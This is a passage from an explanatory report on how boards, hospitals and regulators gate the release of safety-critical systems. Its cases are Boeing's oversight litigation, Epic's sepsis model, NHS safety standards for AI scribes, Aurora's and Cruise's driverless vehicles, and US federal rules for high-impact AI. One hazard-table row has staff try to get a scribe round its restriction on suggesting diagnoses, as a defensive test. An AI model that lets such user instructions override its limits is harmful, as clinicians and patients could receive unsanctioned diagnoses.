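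A board deciding whether to release a product should read the same report differently. Despite the training and analysis, the measured result had not changed in two years. That is a reason to ask what would have to change before production could speed up, whether or not anyone could be sued for failing to ask. Boeing did delay some production increases, and according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the court noted that the board had agreed to slow production for quality and safety. But the reporting that protected the directors had not ensured that somebody put the bolts back, and the FAA's audit after the blowout listed 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules.

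Zurn had a good reason to set the standard there. Managers would have an incentive to write fewer candid reports to a board if every such report became evidence against its members.

### Minutes as evidence

Both Boeing cases relied heavily on company documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, inspect a company's books and records before they sue. In the first case, shareholders built their complaint on a very large collection of records obtained this way. If the records a company hands over contain no sign of a safety discussion, a judge may infer that none took place. In the second case, Boeing's lawyers used the records to show that the discussions had happened. After the 2021 ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could produce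 to shareholders.

Formal minutes have become more important since March 2025, when Delaware narrowed what shareholders can inspect. The law now lists the records they can inspect. In an oversight case, the main ones are the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of the actions they took, and the materials directors received in connection with those actions. The list does not include emails between a chief executive and the directors, which helped show how Boeing's board responded to the Lion Air crash. Shareholders must also describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity.

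Courts can make exceptions. If a company has no minutes, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent, which could include emails. Shareholders can also obtain other specific records if they show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential to their purpose. A company that keeps proper minutes can usually limit the inquiry to them.

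This gives directors a strong incentive to keep good minutes, but also to have lawyers write them with a future judge in mind. A minute that "the board discussed safety" only reassures, because a secretary could write it after almost any meeting. A more useful minute of a release decision would identify the evidence pack, the failed tests, the directors' questions and the answers they received, any dissent, and who must do what by when. If the board itself makes the decision, shareholders will also be able to inspect the evidence pack. That is a good reason to include unfavorable results, because a pack without them would look much worse after an accident.

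### Does the duty cover AI?

The cases so far concerned kickbacks, food, aircraft and harassment, so lawyers who apply the duty to AI are arguing by analogy. The analogy with Blue Bell is close for a company whose main product is an AI model. If a dangerous failure could destroy the business, its directors can hardly claim that safety is only the engineers' concern. The argument is weaker for a retailer with a customer-service chatbot, but stronger again for a hospital group that uses AI to decide which patients need urgent treatment.

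An article on Mondaq argues that AI has spread so quickly that even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting system that Caremark requires, and that scattered controls in individual departments are not enough. It also argues that fragmented AI regulation leaves directors without a baseline to assure them they have done their duty. It recommends a company-wide AI policy, a committee whose charter includes AI, and possibly a director with relevant experience.

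The 2026 Boeing opinion supports a narrower view. Zurn distinguished between legal compliance, where directors have no discretion to let the company break the rules, and business risk, where they have wide discretion. She cited a 2022 ruling on a cyberattack, in which the court knew of no Delaware case that had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. An AI tool that gives customers bad answers may be an expensive mistake without being unlawful. On this view, the lack of regulation that the Mondaq article raises as a concern protects directors, because there are fewer legal duties they could be liable for ignoring.

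Courts will probably take the narrower view of most AI failures. That view will protect directors less as more AI rules become binding, because a report that a model has missed a legally required safety test concerns compliance as well as business risk. Even now, it offers little protection to an AI developer's board that receives no safety reports at all. The claim against Boeing's directors went ahead even though the aircraft was certified and the company had a specialist regulator.

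A board's reporting system could also track the wrong thing, such as a task staff no longer use the model for. Regular reports on that task might convince a court that the board was paying attention. But Erpenbach, writing about corporate boards in general and not Delaware, calls a clean process "evidence of diligence, not a substitute for it".

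## A hospital sepsis predictor: testing a bought system before use

Many organizations buy AI systems that the vendor has already tested, but a hospital cannot learn from those tests how a system will perform with its own patients, staff and record-keeping. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside the company had evaluated it adequately. When independent researchers did, they found it much less accurate than the vendor had reported.

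Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often miss the first signs. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

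### The 2021 test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. This definition gave 2,552 cases, or 7% of stays.

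Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the counts were:

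| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 (12%) were correct. Staff therefore had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, and people who answer that many false alarms start to ignore them. The model also missed two out of three patients with sepsis, which is dangerous if staff take the absence of an alert as a good sign.

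An alert was about twice as likely for a patient with sepsis (33%) as for one without (17%). An alert therefore raised the chance of sepsis from 7% to only 12%, and no alert lowered it to 5%. Doctors had already recognized most of the 843 cases. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts for each case in which the model might have helped.

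Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUROC figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Singh thought this definition was imprecise and of little use to a hospital, though he did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

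The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. When researchers later tested the model using only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

### Epic's reply and the second version

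Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before switching the model on, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have missed. A spokesperson added, in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures.

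Epic's argument about thresholds is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, was poor. Epic's argument about tuning is stronger, but it is a reason to test locally, because if each hospital has to adjust the model, the vendor's figures describe a version that somebody else adjusted.

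Later studies found that results depended heavily on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the first version did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, pooled three studies of that version and found an AUROC of 0.65, and that chance explained little of the variation between hospitals.

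Epic had meanwhile released a second version in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, based on suspected infection with organ dysfunction. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare them, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

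| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only the time before clinicians suspected sepsis. The 2021 figures are therefore out of date as a measure of Epic's current product.

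A hospital still could not have relied on another hospital's results. Michigan missed 40% of cases at its threshold of 14, and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of all cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% (0.60 × 0.70). The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. All four health systems had tuned the model, so the study has no results for a hospital that uses it untuned.

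By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study. If they'd had to pass a gate again every year, each would have had to justify continuing to use it.

### England's two safety standards

England has a formal gate for health software, made up of two standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates both to 2009 and the current versions to 2018. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, general practices and care providers that deploy their products. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that an NHS organization must not buy a product without DCB0129 assurance or use it without DCB0160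 assurance.

Both standards require much the same work. The organization names a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety. The officer's team keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient, how severe and how likely each harm is, and which controls reduce it. A clinical safety case report then summarizes the safety case, a form of argument that developers of driverless cars also use. The hospital needs this report before it starts using the product.

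The manufacturer can give every customer the same safety case, but each hospital has to write its own because some hazards depend on local conditions. For example, the manufacturer can warn that the sepsis model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. Only the hospital knows how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts and who answers alerts overnight.

This gate specifies conditions, evidence and a named officer, but there is very little enforcement. No central body monitors compliance, so Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in early 2025. Among the 147 that gave enough data, the median organization had both safety cases for 25.6% of its digital tools. Across all tools with data, 70.1% had neither. A missing document does not prove a tool is unsafe. The organizations also clearly counted tools in different ways,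 since three hospital trusts reported only three each and another reported 1,115. Even so, most of these tools seem to have gone into use without passing the gate.

The legal duty is also weaker than "mandatory" suggests, because NHS bodies must only "have regard to" the two standards. New powers let the government make such standards binding on NHS bodies from July 2025 and on IT suppliers from February 2026, and NHS England expects revised versions of the two standards to be made under these powers. Members of its 2025 focus groups called for clearer consequences for non-compliance and identified AI as a critical gap. A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026. Until a revision takes effect, the 2018 versions apply.

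### A note-drafting tool at the gate

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies both standards to them. A hospital must check that the supplier has completed DCB0129, assign its own safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents. Hospitals may not use a pilot to get around these rules, and pilots may last at most four months.

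NHS England names missing information, wrong information and delay as hazards, and warns that scribes may work less well for some accents and speech disorders. A hospital's log could include entries like these, each with a test that the hospital can run itself:

| Hazard | Control | Local test |
|---|---|---|
| The note omits a drug allergy | The clinician reads and approves each note before it enters the record | Plant omissions in draft notes and count how many clinicians catch |
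| The note attributes a relative's symptoms to the patient | The clinician can correct who said what | Measure errors in consultations with a third person present |
| The tool mishears patients with some accents | Clinicians write those patients' notes themselves | Compare error rates between groups of patients |
| A user's instruction leads the tool to suggest a diagnosis | The supplier restricts what the tool will produce | Have staff try to get around the restriction |

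The first control matters most, and it is easy to test badly. If clinicians approve 99% of drafts without changes, the drafts may be excellent, or nobody may be reading them. The hospital can find out which by planting errors in some drafts and checking whether clinicians catch them.

Buyers get limited help from public information about these products. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* (2026), a survey of 121 AI scribes, found a data-protection statement for 73% of them but rarely any supporting evidence, and concluded that clinicians may struggle to verify whether a product meets NHS safety standards. NHS England has since opened a registry where suppliers certify themselves and deposit their documents. NHS England checks that each submission is complete but does not endorse the supplier. The registry saves hospitals from having to collect the documents, but an entry is still a supplier's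 own confirmation, like the one TSB's board relied on.

### When the vendor changes the product

A hospital's approval covers only the version it tested. Epic's second model used the same 0 to 100 scale as the first, but a hospital that kept its old threshold would not have known how many alerts to expect. The four health systems in the 2026 study retrained the new model on their own records before switching, then kept calculating the old scores in the background for comparison. They could not first test both versions with alerts hidden from staff, because staff already depended on the alerts.

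A hospital in that position can keep the old version live while it runs the new one in the background, where nobody sees the alerts. To do so, it needs a contract that lets it postpone an update for a few months. Without that clause, the vendor can replace the version the hospital approved with one it has not approved.

An AI scribe's supplier can replace the underlying language model, edit its instructions or add a feature, and the screen may look the same. NHS England tells hospitals to review any change in function in case it alters the product's regulatory status. For example, a scribe that starts recommending treatment may become a medical device. NHS England also wants hospitals to collect and analyze their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. DCB0129 and DCB0160 cover updates, but NHS England acknowledges that software teams have moved from single large releases to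 continuous small ones since the standards were designed.

The hospital should decide in advance which changes go back to the safety officer, because a full new safety case for every small update would be impractical and officers would soon be signing them unread. The supplier gives notice of every change, and the hospital reruns a fixed set of its own cases on the new version. If the results stay within limits the safety officer set beforehand, the approval stands. A new underlying model, a new function or a new group of patients goes back to the officer before use. The hospital should not show the supplier the test cases, because the supplier could tune the product to them.

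This is less strict than the British government's reference model for AI in public services, under which a top-tier service stops until the department has validated the supplier's new model. Stopping is safer where staff can easily do without the tool, but a ward that relies on sepsis alerts may be worse off with no alerts than with alerts from the previous version.

### Can a small hospital afford this?

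Wong and colleagues noted in 2026 that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. A small hospital may have no data scientist to run the tests, and the second version of Epic's model is more complex than the first. Suppliers complain about the cost of providing the same evidence to one NHS trust after another. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, proposes that a product assessed once should be available to the whole health service.

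Shared assessment makes sense for whatever is the same everywhere, such as a product's cybersecurity or data handling. It cannot set a threshold that ranges from 14 to 37 between hospitals. But hospitals could still share much of the work by using the method of the study that found this range. The four health systems in the study agreed on a definition of sepsis and a method of analysis, each ran the analysis on its own records, and they pooled the results without exchanging patient data. A small hospital could run the same analysis if a larger one, or a regional body, supplied the code.

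The local test can be small, because a small sample is enough to reveal a large failure. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model in the background until it has seen 40 cases, which takes about 1,200 patient visits at the average rate in the 2026 study. A model that catches 60% of cases would usually find between 18 and 30 of them. One that catches 33%, as the first version did at Michigan, would usually find between 7 and 19. The hospital could not measure sensitivity precisely or compare groups of patients, but it would very probably notice if its model caught only 33% of cases.

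In England, hospitals that lack the tools or skills for DCB0160 can ask for help from their integrated care board, which plans local NHS services. More support may follow. A national commission on AI in healthcare heard complaints about duplicated checks and found wide agreement that AI needs continuous monitoring after release, techUK reported in its response to the findings. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026).

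Some hospitals will still be unable to run even a small test. They could wait until a nearby hospital with similar patients has tested the product, then borrow that hospital's staff to check the threshold. If they go ahead without any test, they will also lack the baseline they need to notice when the model gets worse.

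## Driverless vehicles: safety cases at Cruise and Aurora

Many developers of driverless vehicles write a safety case, which combines several kinds of evidence into one argument. They do so because even human drivers travel too far between fatal crashes for developers to check safety by counting them. A hospital, by comparison, needs only about 40 cases of sepsis to notice that a prediction model misses most of them.

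Aurora, which makes a self-driving system for trucks, completed a safety case before its driverless launch in Texas in 2025. Within three weeks of the launch, it put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and its staff did not tell regulators about the dragging.

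### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

The rule of three gives the same answer, about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred in that distance, the requirement would rise to more than 430 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

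Rates of more common events can be tested with less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches those rates by driving about 4 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. But few fleets will drive that far without a crash.

Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that Aurora's trucks had covered more than 250,000 driverless miles by early 2026 with what the company called a perfect safety record. At the human rate for reported crashes, human drivers would have about a 62% chance of covering that distance without one. The comparison is rough because the human rate includes every kind of road and vehicle, but it means the perfect record is weak evidence. Aurora also issued four major software releases in that period,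 so no single version drove all those miles.

### From one claim to five hundred

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. In Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this claim into five principles: the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously and withstand threats, and the company is trustworthy. It then breaks each principle into narrower claims until a team can support each one with evidence such as a test result, a training procedure or an audit.

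The number of claims depends on how the trucks are used. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 for trucks with an operator at the wheel, almost 500 for trucks without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run themselves.

Each claim also depends on assumptions about where and when the vehicle will drive. At launch, Aurora's trucks could drive themselves in sustained winds of up to 25 miles per hour. They could not handle ice, so the company committed to keeping them off icy roads. The claim that the trucks are safe between Dallas and Houston therefore depends on somebody checking for ice and having the authority to cancel a trip.

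Engineers test the requirements behind each claim. If the vehicle passes, they add the result to the evidence and close the claim. If it fails, the company has to fix the problem, reduce the risk, or ask its Safety Review Board, a group of senior managers, to accept the risk. The board also hears about assumptions, limitations and open findings every quarter. It can approve, restrict or postpone operations, or reject the safety case.

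A closed safety case can therefore include failed tests whose risks the managers accepted. These acceptances are in effect waivers, and directors should ask for a list of them.

Board members should not expect a single figure for confidence in the whole argument. Multiplying the confidence in each claim, as Barrett and colleagues did for seven components, would give only 3% for 500 independent claims at 99.3% each. That figure is far too low for Aurora, because many claims overlap and a flaw in one training procedure does not make a truck dangerous. But it is a reason to ask which claims are essential to the argument.

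### Why developers combine evidence

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever developers did. Aurora uses several methods, each with different gaps:

| Evidence | How Aurora uses it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Replays events from the road, then varies them; builds crashes its trucks have never met | Covers only what engineers think to model, as accurately as they model it |
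| Track tests | Stages rare situations, such as a pedestrian lying in the lane | Allows few repetitions, in tidy surroundings |
| Supervised driving | Replays moments when an operator took over, to see what the truck would have done | The outcome without the operator is itself a simulation |
| Incident data | Tracks warning signs, such as a rise in hard braking | Arrives only after something has started to go wrong |
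| Staged operation | Starts on one route by day, then adds night driving and longer routes | Exposes the public to whatever the other methods missed |

Aurora used simulation to re-create fatal crashes that involved human-driven heavy trucks between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and the company concluded that the system would have prevented all 29.

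This is good evidence that the system avoids some deadly human mistakes. But records of human crashes contain few examples of mistakes that only a machine would make. A truck could pass all 29 simulations and still do something that hardly any human driver would do, as Cruise's car did in San Francisco.

### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact.

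Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in traffic can cause another collision, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. Aurora's trucks, by contrast, are designed to immobilize themselves once they have stopped completely after a collision.

The collision does not show whether Cruise launched too early. Its cars had carried passengers without a driver since 2021, and this was the first time one had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise told regulators after the collision, but not the safety of the cars. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) released, is therefore strong evidence about the disclosures but does not assess the launch.

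Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It reconstructed the next day almost by the minute:

| 3 October 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posts in a chat channel with 77 members that the car moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath |
| 6:25 a.m. | The chief operating officer messages six senior leaders, including chief executive Kyle Vogt, about it |
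| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to correct the company's public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise meets California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers and safety staff ask senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they have a fix |

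Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against grounding the fleet because they thought the cars' overall record was too good to justify it. Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case". But the record was too short to show that such failures were rare. One failure in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost one per million miles. The cause was a flaw in the cars' design, so any car in the fleet could have failed the same way that afternoon.

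Cruise needed a stop condition, such as grounding the fleet whenever a car moves with a person underneath it. Then the decision to ground the fleet would not have depended on two executives who were trying to expand the service and were under attack in the press. Aurora's policy lets any employee report a problem that might require grounding its test fleet. That helps, but Cruise's engineers did ask about grounding the fleet, and their managers said no.

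### What the regulators learned

Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. Notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". During the NHTSA meeting, Wood's internet connection kept failing. He paused the video at the moment of impact and did not resume it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

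Accounts of the DMV meeting conflict. Most of the Cruise staff who attended said Wood played the full video, though with interruptions. DMV officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. An examination of Wood's computer could not establish which account was right, but both sides agree that Cruise did not tell the officials about the dragging. The video played properly and led to a discussion of the dragging only at a later meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies.

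Readers of TSB's final test report likewise had to find its most important fact for themselves. Evidence packs should state the worst known fact in words on the first page, so that decision-makers do not have to look for it in a video or an appendix.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours but did not upload it for the DMV until 13 October. Its first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A paralegal was mainly responsible for these reports, and the company's lawyers provided little oversight. Press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after senior leaders knew it had not.

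Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude, and did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. It reasoned that a company hiding something from the DMV would hardly have given NHTSA the same video. But some employees recalled colleagues being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators.

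### The power to suspend

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permit on two grounds. California's rules require suspension when a company's practices make it necessary for public safety, and the DMV doubted that Cruise's cars could respond safely after a collision with a pedestrian. The rules also cover acts and omissions that make testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and the DMV applied this to Cruise's silence about the dragging, which had made it harder for the department to judge the cars' safety.

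Had Cruise disclosed everything on 3 October, only the second ground would have disappeared. Its cars would still have had the same fault.

The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. The DMV asked for an analysis of the causes, proof that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation of why it had not shared complete data at first. A go-live gate should also require the company that wants to operate to produce the evidence.

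The DMV's power to stop a fleet in a day is much stronger enforcement than a recommendation from reviewers, but it depends on getting the raw data about as quickly. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, and three weeks passed between the collision and the suspension.

Cruise also recalled its cars, and much of its senior leadership left in December. Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024 the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise. The company faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000.

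### Who approved Aurora's launch

Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 and says it validated the decision to launch through its safety case framework. Under its published process, the Safety Review Board makes the launch decision and gives final sign-off, and chief executive Chris Urmson is ultimately accountable for safety. The safety report came out shortly before the launch, so it describes how the board would decide but not which risks the board accepted.

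The board's members run functions such as software, hardware and operations. They know the system well, but each is responsible for the risks from their own department, and the company needed a product to sell. Jacobs reports that Aurora lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million. An outside panel of transport safety experts meets with Aurora every month to advise it, and the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited its safety management in 2024. Neither can refuse a launch in the process Aurora describes.

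Heavy Duty Trucking reported that PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the base vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed on 16 May and moved the observer, who had ridden in the back on some trips, to the front.

Aurora was confident that safety did not require this, and cited 2.7 million tests of nearly 10,000 requirements, an average of about 270 tests each. If the tests were independent and the truck passed them all, the rule of three means that the failure rate in the situations an average requirement covers could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. The number of tests that involved PACCAR's prototype parts would be more informative than the total.

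Public accounts left the observer's job unclear. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. Aurora said the observer would not operate the vehicle, and a spokesperson told Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, that observers could sit in any seat. The change added little safety if Aurora was right, but if observers could take over, trips with one in front were weaker evidence of how the trucks would perform with nobody there.

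PACCAR may simply have been cautious about its reputation or liability. Even so, Aurora had closed its safety case while PACCAR still had a concern about the base vehicle. A developer should get critical suppliers' conditions in writing before the go-live gate, because a supplier that can impose a restriction after launch already has some authority over the release decision.

### Aurora in 2026

Jacobs reports that Aurora had 30 trucks by early 2026, 10 of them fully driverless. Many still carried an observer because manufacturers such as PACCAR required one. In July Aurora introduced a second generation, which used new hardware on trucks from another manufacturer, International, and had nobody in the driver's seat. Power Progress' *Aurora launches second-gen driverless trucks in U.S* (2026) reports that Aurora closed its safety case again for the new truck and hardware before launch, as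 a developer should after such a large change.

Aurora had 10 driverless routes by then, and its trucks had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, less than 0.2% of the 275 million. In August, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the permits came days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules that allowed them. In October, Aurora forecast that its 2027 revenue would be 150% higher than in late 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

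As the fleet grows, it will drive the miles that a small fleet could not, but it will also expose more people to a rare fault before anyone notices it.

### Trying to defeat a safety case

Critics often say that safety cases gather only supporting evidence. Aurora's process is open to this criticism because the company assigns each claim to a team whose task is to produce evidence that satisfies it. Honest engineers can do this well without ever looking for a situation in which the claim is false.

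Defenders of safety cases reply that reviewers can be told to look for reasons to doubt a claim, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "defeaters". A reviewer assumes that a claim is false and works out how that could have happened. Each plausible explanation stays open until somebody rules it out with evidence, changes the system or narrows the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a robotaxi makes itself safer by pulling over after a minor collision. A reviewer might ask what happens if the car has misjudged where the impact was, or if somebody is underneath. Both questions could be tested inexpensively with a dummy on a closed track. They are easy to think of after the Cruise collision, but a reviewer whose whole job was to defeat the claim would have been more likely to raise them beforehand.

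Outside review does not always go this far. Lockridge reports that Edge Case, a safety consultancy, found Aurora's safety case "well-structured", but a well-structured argument can contain a false claim. Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, has a third party assess its framework, its arguments and the evidence for each claim. That is more demanding, though a reviewer who only assesses the evidence on file may miss a test that nobody ran. Boards should ask which claims the reviewers tried to defeat and how many they reopened, because reviewers who reopened none out of 500 probably did not try very hard.

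The reply is limited because developers usually choose and pay their reviewers, who may share the engineers' blind spots. Reviewers can also keep raising doubts indefinitely, so the gate needs a rule, set in advance, about which doubts must be resolved before launch. A board can test reviewers by planting a flawed claim in the safety case and checking whether they find it, much as a hospital can test clinicians who approve AI-drafted notes.

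## US federal agencies: high-impact AI that must comply or stop

US federal agencies must stop using a high-impact AI system that lacks the required safeguards, unless an official exempts it. Cruise's cars, by contrast, kept driving until California suspended the company's permit. Vought (2025) set the federal rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum to agency heads usually called M-25-21. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

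Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept many of its safeguards. These safeguards apply to nearly the whole executive branch, but not to national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

### What counts as high-impact

A use of AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, access to public services, health or safety. This applies even if a human signs off. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, screening job applicants, detecting benefit fraud and tracking private vehicles over time. An official can overturn the presumption for a particular system by notifying the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

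Many disputed cases depend on the words "principal basis". In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that it had presumed were high-impact but determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, Palantir software that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE only produces addresses, which are not a principal basis for any decision, although a wrong address could send officers to the wrong home.

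Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, thought it would be easier to determine whether the AI plays any part in decision-making. Her test would probably catch tools like ELITE, but agencies would have to assess many more systems, and they have few people who can do it. Fewer than 3% of the federal technical jobs advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

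Departments apply the test very differently. Veterans Affairs classed 59% of its AI uses as high-impact, while Health and Human Services classed two of nearly 450 that way, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The category was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)). However, the memorandum lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use.

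### Seven practices and no pass mark

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test it before deployment in a way that reflects real use, and plan how to reduce the risks;
- write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor it for harm and for changes in the system or its use;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep it under human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
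- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment is the best part of the design because the official who accepts the risk cannot later claim to have been unaware of objections. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official must receive the reviewer's comments and sign.

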